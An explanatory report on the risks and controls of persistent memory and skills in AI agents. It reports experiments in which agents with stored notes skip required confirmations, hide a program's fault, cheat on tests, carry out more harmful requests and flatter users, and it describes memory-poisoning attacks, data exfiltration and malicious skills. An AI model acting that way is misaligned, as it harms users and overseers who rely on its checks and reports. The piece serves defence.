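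A company can run a simpler test on its own work. Lorica suggests comparing an agent with an identical one whose memory is wiped between tasks, and tracking accuracy, cost and how often a person has to step in. For expense claims, the company could give both agents the same fifty receipts, including some scans that are too large and a few that involve a portal neither agent has used. If the agent with memory does better only on the oversized scans, it has learned the familiar portal's size limit. If it also does better on the new portal, it has learned something more general about uploading receipts.

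## What goes wrong with stored memories and skills?

Attackers have put malicious skills in public collections, and companies have tried to plant favourable notes about themselves in the memory of AI assistants. An agent can also do harm without being attacked, by turning a passing remark into a rule or by becoming less cautious as it gains experience. The evidence for this second kind of failure comes from experiments, although some used recent models and one ran OpenClaw itself.

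### One-off requests that become standing rules

Suppose the expenses agent asks for confirmation before deleting some duplicate scans, and the employee answers, "Go ahead, no need to check with me." The agent saves a note that the employee doesn't want to confirm actions. In April it submits a claim with the wrong bank details without asking first.

Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, tested this kind of mistake, mainly on Claude models. Each agent worked on one of 20 small coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When it asked the user to confirm, the user told it to stop asking, and the agent finished the chore and wrote a note. The researchers then loaded the note into a new session with a simulated high-stakes task, such as a large payment run. In every high-stakes task, the agent could have found a reason to stop by looking around or running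 an optional check.

Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 skipped the necessary check in fewer than 1% of attempts. With their own notes, Sonnet 4.6 skipped it in 66% to 81% of attempts and Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%, depending on the kind of task. All the notes came from coding tasks, but they increased skipping about as much in everyday tasks as in coding.

Liang and colleagues define the mistake in terms of scope. Let sc(*H*) be the situations in which the lesson of the original session *H* is justified, and sc(*m*) the situations the note *m* applies to as written. The note is too broad if sc(*m*) includes anything outside sc(*H*). For example, "When deleting duplicate scans, don't ask" keeps the original scope, but shortening it to "don't ask" makes it apply to every task. If one later task in ten is a clean-up, and acting without asking is harmful in the other nine, an agent that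 always follows the shorter note does harm in nine tasks out of ten.

An agent can also apply a correctly scoped note too broadly, so careful wording solves only part of the problem. A model that rated 599 of the notes judged 93% of them broader than what the user had said. But even when given the original transcript with the user's exact words, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 still skipped the check in 10% to 60% of attempts. A note's breadth also didn't consistently predict how often it led to unsafe actions, so a person who approves notes by reading them could let dangerous ones through.

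These rates don't measure how often the mistake happens in real use. The researchers designed the tasks to provoke it and loaded the note every time, whereas a product might never retrieve a note about deleting files during a payment run.

Notes can also go wrong when an agent merges separate facts or keeps outdated ones. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) give the example of an office assistant that read two emails offering severance pay, £15,000 to one employee and £25,000 to another, and summarised them as a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000, which nobody had offered. In another example, an assistant used an old postcode from memory even though the email thread it was answering contained the correction.

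In a shared store, such a note may also look better supported than it is. If ten agents read that claims need no confirmation, and each records a claim that went through, a later review will find ten sessions that agree, even though all ten agents relied on the same note. The experiments tested agents one at a time, so they don't measure how far an error spreads in practice.

Developers mostly respond by tying a lesson to its evidence or its setting, as Codex and Copilot do. This helps little with a note such as "don't ask for confirmation", which is about a person rather than a project. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) proposes trying to disprove a lesson before saving it, and reports fewer harmful updates and less damage to tasks the agent could already do. For the employee's remark, such a test would have to include a case such as a payment, so a person or a model would have to think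 of payments while the agent is deleting scans.

### Hostile text that ends up in memory

Agents read web pages, emails and documents that strangers wrote, and a model can mistake text in them for instructions. Security researchers call this prompt injection. In an agent with no memory, the effect normally ends with the session, but an instruction saved to memory can influence every later session that loads it.

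The security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated this in ChatGPT's Mac app. TechRadar's *Hacker creates false memories in ChatGPT to steal victim data* reports that hostile text could make ChatGPT save a false memory, which then caused it to send later conversations to an attacker's server. OpenAI introduced a partial fix. Researchers at the security company Radware later found another vulnerability, ZombieAgent, which involved ChatGPT's memory and its connections to other services. Attackers could exploit it without the user clicking anything. OpenAI patched it in December 2025, according to the OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026).

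Companies have since used the technique for marketing. Microsoft (2026) reported that they were hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking the button opens the reader's assistant with a prompt that also tells it to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft found more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. These figures count attempts and don't show how many assistants saved the instruction or changed their recommendations. If an assistant did save it, a user who later asked for advice on accounting software would have little reason to connect the answer with an article they had summarised months earlier.

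Microsoft advises people to check where a link leads before clicking it and to review and delete saved memories regularly, according to The Decoder. This advice is sensible but leaves the work to the user, and reviewing and deleting memories suits a list better than ChatGPT's newer summary.

A planted procedure could do more harm than a planted preference, because an agent carries out its steps. Liang and colleagues cite earlier research in which attackers implanted false experiences for an agent to imitate, and made an agent store harmful records just by asking it questions. Limits on access, such as cutting Codex's consolidation agent off from the network, reduce the damage even when the model treats planted text as a real instruction. But these limits apply only while the agent is writing the note, and a later session that loads the note may have access to email, files and the web.

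### What the scans of public skills found

A skill's scripts usually run with the user's own access to files and the network. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, found a skill presented as a calculator whose code gave an outsider control of the user's computer. An attacker can also write instructions into a skill that tell the agent to ignore a safety rule or hide what it is doing.

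The best-known attack, ClawHavoc, hit ClawHub, OpenClaw's public skill collection, early in 2026. Jiang and colleagues report that nearly 1,200 malicious skills stole cryptocurrency wallets, passwords saved in browsers and the keys that programs use to access online services. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a Cisco count of more than 800 malicious skills, or about 20% of ClawHub. That would mean ClawHub held only about 4,000 skills, few enough that a determined attacker could flood it.

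Several groups have scanned larger collections. Their results range from a quarter of all skills to fewer than one in a thousand, mostly because they counted different things.

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of skills. Vulnerabilities included malicious code, careless code and patterns that could enable harm, such as overly broad access to files. Skills with scripts had about twice the odds of containing a vulnerability. The study rated 5.2% of skills as high severity, meaning they contained a pattern that strongly suggested malice or created an immediate risk.

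Liu, Chen and colleagues counted only skills they could confirm were malicious. Software flagged 4,287 of 98,380 skills as suspicious, and the researchers ran each of those in an isolated environment containing fake passwords. They then reviewed by hand the 762 that did something suspicious, such as sending the passwords to an outside address, and confirmed that 157 were malicious.

Two other scans also relied on people to confirm what software had flagged. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) looked for skills that hide a harmful purpose behind a useful one, and *Technical Report* (2026) looked for skills that install malware or steal data.

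| Scan | Skills examined | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 from two collections, December 2025 | Malicious code, careless code or a risky pattern | 26.1% |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 from the same two collections, January 2026 | Malicious behaviour, confirmed by running the skill and reviewing it | 157 skills (0.16%) |
| *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* | 134,934 from three marketplaces, 2026 | A hidden malicious purpose, confirmed by people who reviewed a sample of the flagged skills | 82 skills (at least 0.06%) |
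| *Technical Report* | All of ClawHub and the 100 most used skills on another site | Malicious skills confirmed by hand, including copies | 76 cases |

The first two rows describe the same collections a month apart. If the high-severity skills (5.2%) had all been malicious, the first scan would have contained about 1,600 malicious skills, yet the second confirmed only 157 in a sample three times as large. Most of the 26.1% were therefore probably careless or risky rather than malicious. Carelessness still matters, because an attacker can exploit a badly written script.

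The confirmed counts are minimums. Liu, Chen and colleagues ran only skills that matched a suspicious pattern, for at most 60 seconds per run, so a skill that waited for a particular date or file could have gone undetected. *Technical Report* doesn't cover everything its software flagged, because there wasn't time to review it all.

A few attackers account for many of the malicious skills. Liu, Chen and colleagues traced 54.1% of the malicious skills they found to one actor, who used a template to impersonate well-known brands. *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, most of which came from a few large campaigns. The number of malicious skills in a collection can therefore change sharply within days as one attacker uploads them or the collection removes them. This number also doesn't measure how many people installed them.

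The maintainers of the two collections removed all 157 skills after Liu, Chen and colleagues reported them. ClawHub began scanning skills once they are published, using VirusTotal, which checks files for known malware, and a language model that examines the code. According to *SkillProbe* (2026), this catches known malicious programs, exposed passwords and obvious hostile instructions in individual skills. Nvidia has also released a scanner (*Scan Before You Install*, 2026).

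But scanners miss many malicious skills. In *MalSkillBench*'s tests, a scanner from the security company Snyk caught 28.7% of them, although 93.2% of its warnings were correct. Another, Skill Security Scan, caught 8.7%. The researchers generated most of the test skills themselves to cover attacks that are rare in public collections, so scanners might do better against common attacks. Even so, a clean result from either scanner is weak evidence that a skill is safe.

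Agents that write their own skills avoid malicious ones written by strangers, but they can still write or use skills unsafely. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao, Ren and colleagues had eight models create a reusable tool during a harmless task, then gave them a similar task in which security mattered. For example, an agent might write a tool that unpacks archives, then use it on an archive designed to overwrite system files. On average, the agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of the 25 cases, either because the tool had a flaw or because they used a sound tool without a necessary check. The models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which are now old, but the reason for the mistake still applies: an agent can't tell from a tool's success on the first task that it would be dangerous on the second.

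### How experience makes agents less cautious

Shao and colleagues also tested whether an agent's own successes could weaken its safety training. They had a coding agent, running the model Qwen3-Coder-480B, work on ordinary software problems for three rounds and save the strategies it learned. Before this, the agent refused 99.4% of requests to write harmful code and produced working harmful code for 0.6%. With the strategies in its context window, it refused 54.4% and produced working harmful code for 20.6%. It neither refused nor succeeded on the other 25%.

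A second experiment gave agents records of past actions and how customers or patients had rated them. A customer service agent might see that refunds had earned high ratings, and then offer one to someone who hadn't asked. Across 40 such cases, leading models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the highly rated action over the right one more than 60% of the time. They never did so without the records. The researchers wrote the records by hand, so the test shows that a misleading history can sway a model, but it doesn't measure how often one would arise.

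They also had an agent build up a history over 100 rounds of simulated customer service. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings. This was one run with an older model, but it suggests that an agent could pass a monthly check shortly before a single session changes how it works.

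Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, also tested whether experience from harmless tasks alone makes agents less safe. Seven models used Agent Workflow Memory to learn routines from ordinary web or household tasks, then received harmful requests. All seven carried out more of these requests after learning than before, on all three benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safest of them on web tasks, carried out 17% of the harmful requests on one benchmark before learning and 23% after.

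Any long addition to a model's input might have this effect. To control for that, the researchers repeated the test with ReasoningBank, then replaced the stored experience with extra system instructions of the same length.

| Harmful web requests carried out | No experience | With experience | Same length, no experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
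| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |

The extra text made almost no difference, so the content of the experience must have caused most of the change. When Zhao, Zhang and colleagues examined individual failures, they found that the stored routines mostly showed the agent how to proceed and contained little about when to stop. Adding more of them to the context window made the problem worse, even though each was harmless on its own.

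Evidence from newer models is mixed, but the concern remains. Liang and colleagues had Claude models repair outdated software tests in ten sessions, where changing the test was correct. Many of the resulting notes were instructions to update a test whenever it didn't match the program. The researchers then gave the models a correct test and a faulty program that they couldn't edit. In one case, the program gave an unknown user administrator rights. The right response was to leave the test alone and report the fault. Claude Sonnet 5 hid the fault in 82% of attempts with its notes and 3% without them.

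They also used ImpossibleBench, in which the tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass them only by cheating. Notes from the repair sessions raised Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%, but Claude Fable 5's only from 18% to 19%. Within the Sonnet and Opus families, the notes affected the newer model more. Fable 5's result shows that a strong model can resist this influence, but one benchmark can't establish that it resists the others. The team included a researcher from Anthropic, which had no commercial reason to exaggerate its models' faults.

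Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested OpenClaw and a similar agent, SecLaw, with models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Each agent had a saved note on how to do a routine job, and following it carelessly would expose a password. The researchers then added up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated, harmless notes about a developer's work. In all seven combinations of agent and model, the agent exposed the password more often when it had more of these notes, and no agent pointed out the danger. With GPT-5.4 the rate reached 10% on OpenClaw and 30% on SecLaw. There were only 20 jobs, so 10% is two of them.

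The obvious remedies help only partly. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat memories as references and decide for itself, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues added examples of refusals to the experience bank, which made GPT-4o safer but less successful at ordinary tasks, apparently because it began to refuse harmless requests.

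Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that checks retrieved notes before the model answers. It caught 97% to 98% of the problems in two simulated offices, but judging by its other scores, roughly half of its warnings were false alarms. If the harness withheld memory after every warning, the agent would often lose notes it needed.

Most tests of stored experience don't measure this kind of harm. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that showing an agent can reuse memories or skills doesn't show that it does so safely. A benchmark that records only whether the agent finished the task would reward it for finishing one it should have refused.

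### When personal history changes the answer

A user's history can also affect answers that should be the same for everyone. In *When Personalization Misleads*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) study cases in which a model answers a factual question correctly without the user's history but incorrectly with it. They argue that the model's internal representations of the user's preferences and of the facts overlap, so one can distort the other.

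In one experiment, larger language models taught small ones to answer 100 factual questions that the small models couldn't answer alone. Students whose teachers had access to a user's history then answered 10.5% less accurately, on average, than students whose teachers didn't. This figure doesn't measure how often the teachers were wrong. All the models were small and open, with at most 32 billion parameters, so the result isn't a good reason to expect the same drop in people who use ChatGPT or Claude.

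Liang and colleagues found a related effect in larger commercial models. In some sessions, a user described a painful event, such as losing a pet, and asked for kindness. The models saved notes about this and later judged the user's work more generously. When the researchers showed Sonnet 4.6 two poems and attributed the weaker one to the user, it preferred that poem 55% of the time with a note and 21% without one. In other sessions, users complained that uncritical feedback had let them down. With notes from those sessions, Opus 4.7 reported flaws in 60% of sound arguments, and in about 1% without them.

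A stored note that the employee was upset about a returned claim could lead the expenses agent to accept an illegible total to avoid giving bad news, or to start rejecting receipts that the accounts department would accept. The employee's feelings are a good reason to phrase a problem gently, but they don't affect whether the total is legible.

Sun and colleagues' method detects when personal history is distorting a factual answer and adjusts the model's internal activity to counteract it. This improved their models' combined score on factual and personal questions by more than 50% on average. The method requires access to the model's internals, which companies that rent a model from OpenAI or Anthropic don't have. They could instead leave personal notes out of the context window for factual questions, but the harness would first have to recognise those questions. Answering "Does this receipt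 meet the policy?", for example, requires the company's rules and perhaps the employee's country, but not the note about last month's complaint.

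## What controls limit what an agent can accumulate?

The six products below differ most in whether a person must accept a new note or skill before an agent uses it. The table describes them as of autumn 2026, except Codex, which it describes as of spring 2026.

| Product | Who decides to write | Default | Approval before use | Can it store code? | Who can inspect and delete | Version history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
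| ChatGPT memory | ChatGPT, or the user on request | On | None | No, only notes about the user | The user, through an incomplete summary | For saved memories, on some plans |
| Claude Code's auto memory | Claude, or the developer on request | On in local sessions | None | Commands, as text | The developer | Date of last change |
| Codex memories | Background agents | Off | None | Yes, as scripts in skills | The developer | None that OpenAI describes for users |
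| Claude Managed Agents | The agent | Off until the developer attaches a store | None for the agent's own notes, optional for dreams | Text files, which could include a script | The developer | Every change, for about 30 days or longer |
| Foundry Skill Optimization | A model, in a run the developer starts | Off until the developer runs it | Required | Plain instructions | The developer | A fixed version of each accepted skill |
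| Hermes Agent | The agent and its background review | On | Optional, off by default apart from some background edits | Yes, as scripts in skills | The user | A log of skill edits with the earlier text |

Only Foundry requires approval for every addition. Memory is on by default in Claude Code, Hermes and, according to Popular Science, ChatGPT. In all three, a new note can take effect without anyone reading it. Codex doesn't ask for approval either, but it saves nothing until the developer turns memories on.

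Several products have a stricter setting that is off by default. Codex can ignore sessions that used the web, Managed Agents can make a store read-only, and Hermes can hold changes for approval. The companies' documentation doesn't give the share of users who turn these settings on, so the defaults are probably the best guide to how most people's agents behave.

### Keeping a session out of memory

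The simplest control is to stop a session from contributing to memory. ChatGPT users can do this with a temporary chat, which never creates or updates memories. They can also make the chat "Unpersonalized", so that ChatGPT answers without using what it remembers. This avoids the distortions that Sun and colleagues found, and suits questions whose answer shouldn't depend on who is asking, such as whether a receipt meets company policy. But the user has to choose a temporary chat before starting, and saving it afterwards turns it into an ordinary chat, which ChatGPT can use for memory.

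In each Codex thread, the developer can separately choose whether Codex uses its existing memories and whether it may later form new memories from the thread. For example, a developer trying a risky shortcut can let Codex use its existing memories without letting it add the shortcut to them.

Another Codex setting guards against hostile text entering memory by excluding threads that used outside sources, such as web search or an MCP connection. For example, Codex might search for an error message and find a forum page with a hidden instruction to remember a malicious program as the standard fix. With the setting on, the instruction could still mislead Codex in that thread, but the background process wouldn't turn it into a memory. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* lists the setting as off by default.

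The setting also discards useful lessons. An agent that reached the expense portal through MCP would never remember the size limit, because Codex would skip every session in which it could learn it. OpenAI's description doesn't mention hostile text in the project's own files or in what the developer pastes into the thread.

### Limiting what the agent can write

In Managed Agents, a developer can attach up to eight memory stores to a session and make any of them read-only. Anthropic enforces the read-only setting in the file system, so writes to a read-only store fail even if text on a web page has led the agent to attempt them. An instruction not to change the store would be much weaker, since the model could fail to follow it.

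For the expenses agent, the company could keep the portal's rules in a read-only store that all sessions share, and give each employee a separate store that the agent can write to. If one employee says "no need to check with me", the resulting note affects only that employee's claims. But useful lessons also stay in that employee's store. If the agent learns about the new 20-megabyte limit while working for one employee, it will keep shrinking everyone else's scans until someone updates the shared store.

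Stores are read-write by default. If a developer attaches one store to every session and keeps this default, any employee's session can change what all the others read.

Nous Research limits how Hermes can edit its notes. Hermes used to have a command that replaced a whole memory entry, but models used it to change a few words and erased the entry's other facts. Nous Research's *Persistent Memory* explains that the agent must now specify the exact words it wants to change, and the rest of the entry stays the same. This prevents some accidental losses, such as an agent deleting the legibility check when it only meant to update the size limit.

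Anthropic has changed what Claude Code saves. Its earlier documentation listed build commands and debugging insights among Claude's notes. By October 2026, Anthropic said that Claude skips anything it can work out from the code, including debugging fixes. Claude still saves the developer's preferences and corrections, and information about decisions, deadlines and outside resources. So it might no longer record that it has to run "make schema", unless the developer had corrected it on that point. This keeps the notes shorter and leaves fewer to go out of date, but Claude may have to work out the same fix more than once.

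Some agents filter the text they save. Codex removes secrets from the memories it generates. Hermes blocks entries that contain invisible characters or match known patterns for prompt injection and password theft. These filters work best on text with a recognisable form, such as a password or a command that sends files to a stranger. They would probably miss an entry like "The employee doesn't want to confirm actions", because it looks like any other preference.

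### Approving changes without reading them

When approval is on, Hermes shows the user each new memory in full in the terminal. In a messaging app, or when the background review tries to save something, Hermes queues the change. It always queues changes to skills because a skill is too long to read in a chat message.

For each queued skill change, the user sees a one-line summary and can approve the change without opening it. A change to the receipt skill might look like this:

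```
Summary:  expense-receipts: simplify the upload steps

Change:   - 3. Make sure the date and total are legible in the copy.
          - 4. Upload the file.
          + 3. Upload the file.
```

In this invented example, the summary is accurate, but the user can tell only from the full text that the agent has dropped the legibility check. The user needs a separate command to see that text, and Nous Research shortens it in messaging apps. Another command approves everything in the queue at once. This design makes it easy to approve changes without reading them, though Nous Research's documentation doesn't give figures for how often people do.

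Even with approval off, Hermes queues the background review's changes to existing memory entries for the user to approve, though the review can still add new entries freely. Hermes saves the full original entry with each queued edit. If the entry changes before the user approves the edit, Hermes won't apply it, so the user can't accidentally approve a change to text they haven't seen.

Reading an agent's notes carefully helps catch obvious mistakes, but Liang and colleagues found that a note's wording is a poor predictor of its effects. A reviewer might reject "don't ask for confirmation" but accept "don't ask when deleting duplicate scans", even though an agent could still apply the second note to a payment and make it without asking.

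Reviewers can also check test results. According to Microsoft's *Agent optimizer in Foundry Agent Service overview (preview)*, developers can compare an agent's scores before and after a proposed change, then decide whether to adopt it. A reviewer who skims the text may still notice that a score has fallen. But the scores reveal only mistakes that the test questions cover. Microsoft doesn't recommend the optimizer for production work while it is in preview.

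### Tracing and undoing a bad note

If nobody catches a mistake before it takes effect, the developer needs a way to find and reverse it. Suppose the expenses agent has a note about compressing large scans. During the portal outage on 6 May, it overwrites this with "Uploads fail at random. Wait and retry." Employees start to complain about unfinished claims, and the developer investigates on 20 May. In Managed Agents, the investigation could go like this:

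1. The developer lists the note's versions. Anthropic's *Memory Versions* describes a field that identifies who made each change, which leads the developer to the session on 6 May.
2. The transcript of that session shows that the failures lasted ten minutes and had nothing to do with file size.
3. The developer retrieves the earlier version and saves its text as the current note. There is no single command to restore it.
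4. The developer searches the logs of later sessions for any that opened the bad note. Each time an agent reads a note, the log records it as an ordinary tool call.

The last step is necessary because restoring the note doesn't repair the work agents did while following the wrong version. The agents may have left claims unfinished or written further notes based on the same mistake.

Anthropic keeps each version of a note for 30 days after the agent or developer writes it, and keeps recent versions for longer unless someone deletes the note. If the agent wrote a note on 28 March and deleted it in June, the old text might already be gone. Developers who need a longer history have to export it.

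Deleting a note doesn't immediately remove its earlier versions, which helps an investigator but is a problem if the note contained a password. To erase the password, the developer has to replace or delete the note and then redact the old version. Anthropic's redaction feature removes the content but keeps the record of who made the change and when. The password could still be in the session's transcript, which remains until the developer deletes it, and a later dream that reads the transcript might copy the password back into memory.

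ChatGPT and Codex also leave the material they learned from in place. To remove a fact from ChatGPT completely, a user has to delete the saved memory, the chat where they first mentioned it, and any other copies, such as those in files or connected apps. Choosing "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the subject up but deletes none of these. OpenAI may keep a log of a deleted saved memory for up to 30 days.

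Resetting memory in Codex clears the memory files and the database behind them but keeps old threads and leaves the feature on, according to *Codex memories 三个选项的长期记忆实现*, a Chinese guide for programmers. Codex could then relearn a wrong lesson from a recent thread unless the developer also excludes that thread.

### Do people open the files?

These tools help only if someone checks what the agent has saved. Claude Code's notes are ordinary text files, which the developer can open with the /memory command. Claude Code shows a message such as "Saved 2 memories" when it writes to them. Hermes also announces changes by default, but it keeps making them if the announcements are turned off.

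According to Nous Research's troubleshooting advice, the most common complaint it hears is that Hermes said it would remember something but didn't have it in the next session. In the large majority of cases, the model had never saved anything. Opening the file would have shown this immediately, so these users had apparently trusted the agent without checking. A wrong entry is harder to discover than a missing one, because the agent answers as if the entry were correct.

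In ChatGPT, a "Sources" list below an answer may show which past chat, saved memory or email contributed to it, and the user can open, correct or delete some of these. The user could then notice, for example, that an answer about an expense claim depends on a conversation from last year. OpenAI warns that the list may leave out some of what influenced the answer.

A developer who reads every note may still be unable to check where each one came from. Claude Code deletes transcripts after a set period but keeps the notes based on them until the developer or Claude removes them. After a few months, a note such as "the client wants no tests for this module" could be all that remains of a conversation about one urgent deadline.

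### Expiry and size limits

Codex has a default limit of 30 days for unused memories, which a company can set anywhere from 0 to 365 days. A longer limit could preserve procedures that developers rarely need. Claude Code's notes have no time limit. Neither policy removes a mistaken note that the agent keeps using.

Size limits vary even more. Hermes's two memory files can hold up to 3,575 characters in total, about 1,300 tokens. A Managed Agents store can hold up to 10,000 notes, and a session can have up to eight stores, for a total of 80,000. When a store is full, the agent can still edit existing notes but can't add new ones.

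A small limit may also make an agent safer, since agents tested by Al-Tawaha and colleagues became less careful as harmless notes accumulated. Hermes's limit keeps its memory files far below the 20,000 tokens in that test. But skills don't count towards the limit, so an agent could still load a lot of accumulated text in one session.

The limit also pushes agents to rewrite their notes. If Hermes has used 2,100 of the 2,200 characters in its main memory file and wants to add a 250-character entry, it must first free about 150. It might drop the second half of "compress scans over 5 MB and check that the total is legible". Similarly, when Claude Code's index grows too long, Claude receives an error with an instruction to rewrite the file. Both products therefore risk losing conditions from their notes, as Zhang, Lin and colleagues observed when a model kept revising its own.

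### Fixing the version of a skill

With OpenAI's Responses API or Foundry, a developer can choose which version of a skill an agent uses. If the developer pins the agent to an earlier version, it won't receive a malicious update from an attacker who has taken over a popular skill, or a bad edit from another agent that shares the skill. Pinning also blocks good updates, so someone has to be responsible for noticing when the pinned version is out of date.

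Hermes handles the skills in a project's folder differently, ignoring them until the user trusts the project. After that, it accepts changes to the skills, but it rescans each changed skill and refuses to load any that the scanner rates as dangerous. This keeps skills current without the user approving every update, but scanners can miss malicious skills, so a fixed version is safer for a skill with access to money or passwords.

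Foundry also restricts where developers can attach a skill. They can add skill versions to a "toolbox", which provides tools and skills to agents from a single address, but the skills must belong to the same project as the toolbox. Developers can't add a skill from a refund project to a payroll agent's toolbox unless someone also creates it in the payroll project.

### Limiting what a skill can do

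The Agent Skills format has an experimental header field called allowed-tools, where a skill's author lists the tools an agent may use without asking permission. Despite its name, the field can reduce control. In products that support the field, a malicious author could use it to avoid the permission prompt that would have alerted the user.

Such a list is a better control if the organisation writes it. *The AI Wire's Microsoft Foundry private skill catalogs enter public preview* (2026) reports that companies can register skills in a private catalog and enforce their rules with lists of allowed tools. Administrators and developers have separate roles in the catalogs, so the person who writes a skill doesn't have to be the one who decides what it may do. Like the optimizer, the catalogs are a preview feature that Microsoft doesn't recommend for production work.

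Codex can ask for approval before running a skill's script, which partly makes up for the lack of approval when its consolidation agent writes the skill. A company can instead have Codex reject these requests automatically. An experimental option sends some approval requests to a second model, which saves people time but means that one model is checking another's judgement.

A sandbox limits the damage if a harmful script runs. Codex offers three levels of file access, from read-only to unrestricted, and at the middle level the developer can decide whether commands may use the network. Without network access, a script that collects passwords can't send them to an attacker.

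A sandbox wouldn't prevent the mistaken payment in the expenses example. The agent needs access to the portal to do its job, and the note that the employee doesn't want to confirm actions leads it to misuse that access. A better control is a rule in the harness that blocks any claim with new bank details until the employee confirms it. In Claude Code, a hook can enforce such a rule. The rule blocks the claim regardless of how many notes the agent has about skipping confirmation, but the company has to anticipate the problem and write the rule.

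In Claude Code, administrators can impose some of these limits on a whole organisation through permissions and a central CLAUDE.md file. Anthropic recommends permissions for anything that needs enforcement, because Claude may not follow the file and a developer can start a session without loading it. Hermes relies more on the computer's own file permissions, so it can change or delete a company's approved skills if they are kept in a shared folder it can write to.

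### Do safety evaluations include accumulated memory?

Developers publish system cards, which report a model's abilities and safety test results, and safety frameworks, which set out when a model needs stronger safeguards. It is unclear whether any recent system card or framework assesses a model together with months of accumulated notes and skills. The documentation for these six products describes settings, scans and logs, but no such assessment.

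Testing a model without its accumulated memory could give a misleading result. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, Claude models often skipped a necessary check when they had their own notes, but almost never did without memory. A safety review triggered only by a new model wouldn't detect that change. Testing once after a month of use might not be enough either, since an agent's behaviour can change suddenly, as it did in Shao and colleagues' customer service simulation.

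Companies could run such a test themselves. In Managed Agents, a developer could attach a real memory store to test sessions as read-only, so that the test couldn't alter it, and compare the results with those from sessions without one. The tasks would need to include requests the agent should refuse and payments it should check before making. Monthly comparisons would show whether the agent was becoming less cautious, at least on those tasks.

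### Data protection and the delay in Europe

Some organisations can't use these features with their most sensitive data. Managed Agents isn't eligible under HIPAA, the main US law on the privacy of health records. The contract OpenAI offers healthcare organisations for handling patient information doesn't cover ChatGPT's newer memory, and OpenAI tells them not to enter such information when using it. A hospital therefore couldn't let either product build memories from patient records, even if staff reviewed every note.

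Data-protection law might also explain why Codex's memories were unavailable in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland at launch, but OpenAI's documentation gives no reason. The feature raises questions under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, because a thread can contain information about customers or colleagues who never agreed to let an agent remember it. *Agent Memory Governance* (Vaughan, 2026) matches Codex's settings to the GDPR's principles. For example, Vaughan suggests that teams handling other people's personal data exclude threads that used outside sources, and that an employee's Codex memories be cleared automatically when they leave.

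Some of the controls Vaughan lists are a weak match for their stated purposes. He recommends deleting memories after 14 to 30 days without use to keep them accurate, but a memory can be false when Codex saves it and remain in use for months. He also lists turning off transcript storage as a transparency measure. This reduces the personal data a company keeps, but it also removes evidence that could explain where a memory came from.

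OpenAI released Codex's memories in these countries in June 2026, so the law evidently didn't rule them out. The delay could have come from preparing to comply with the law, or from a gradual release for commercial or technical reasons.
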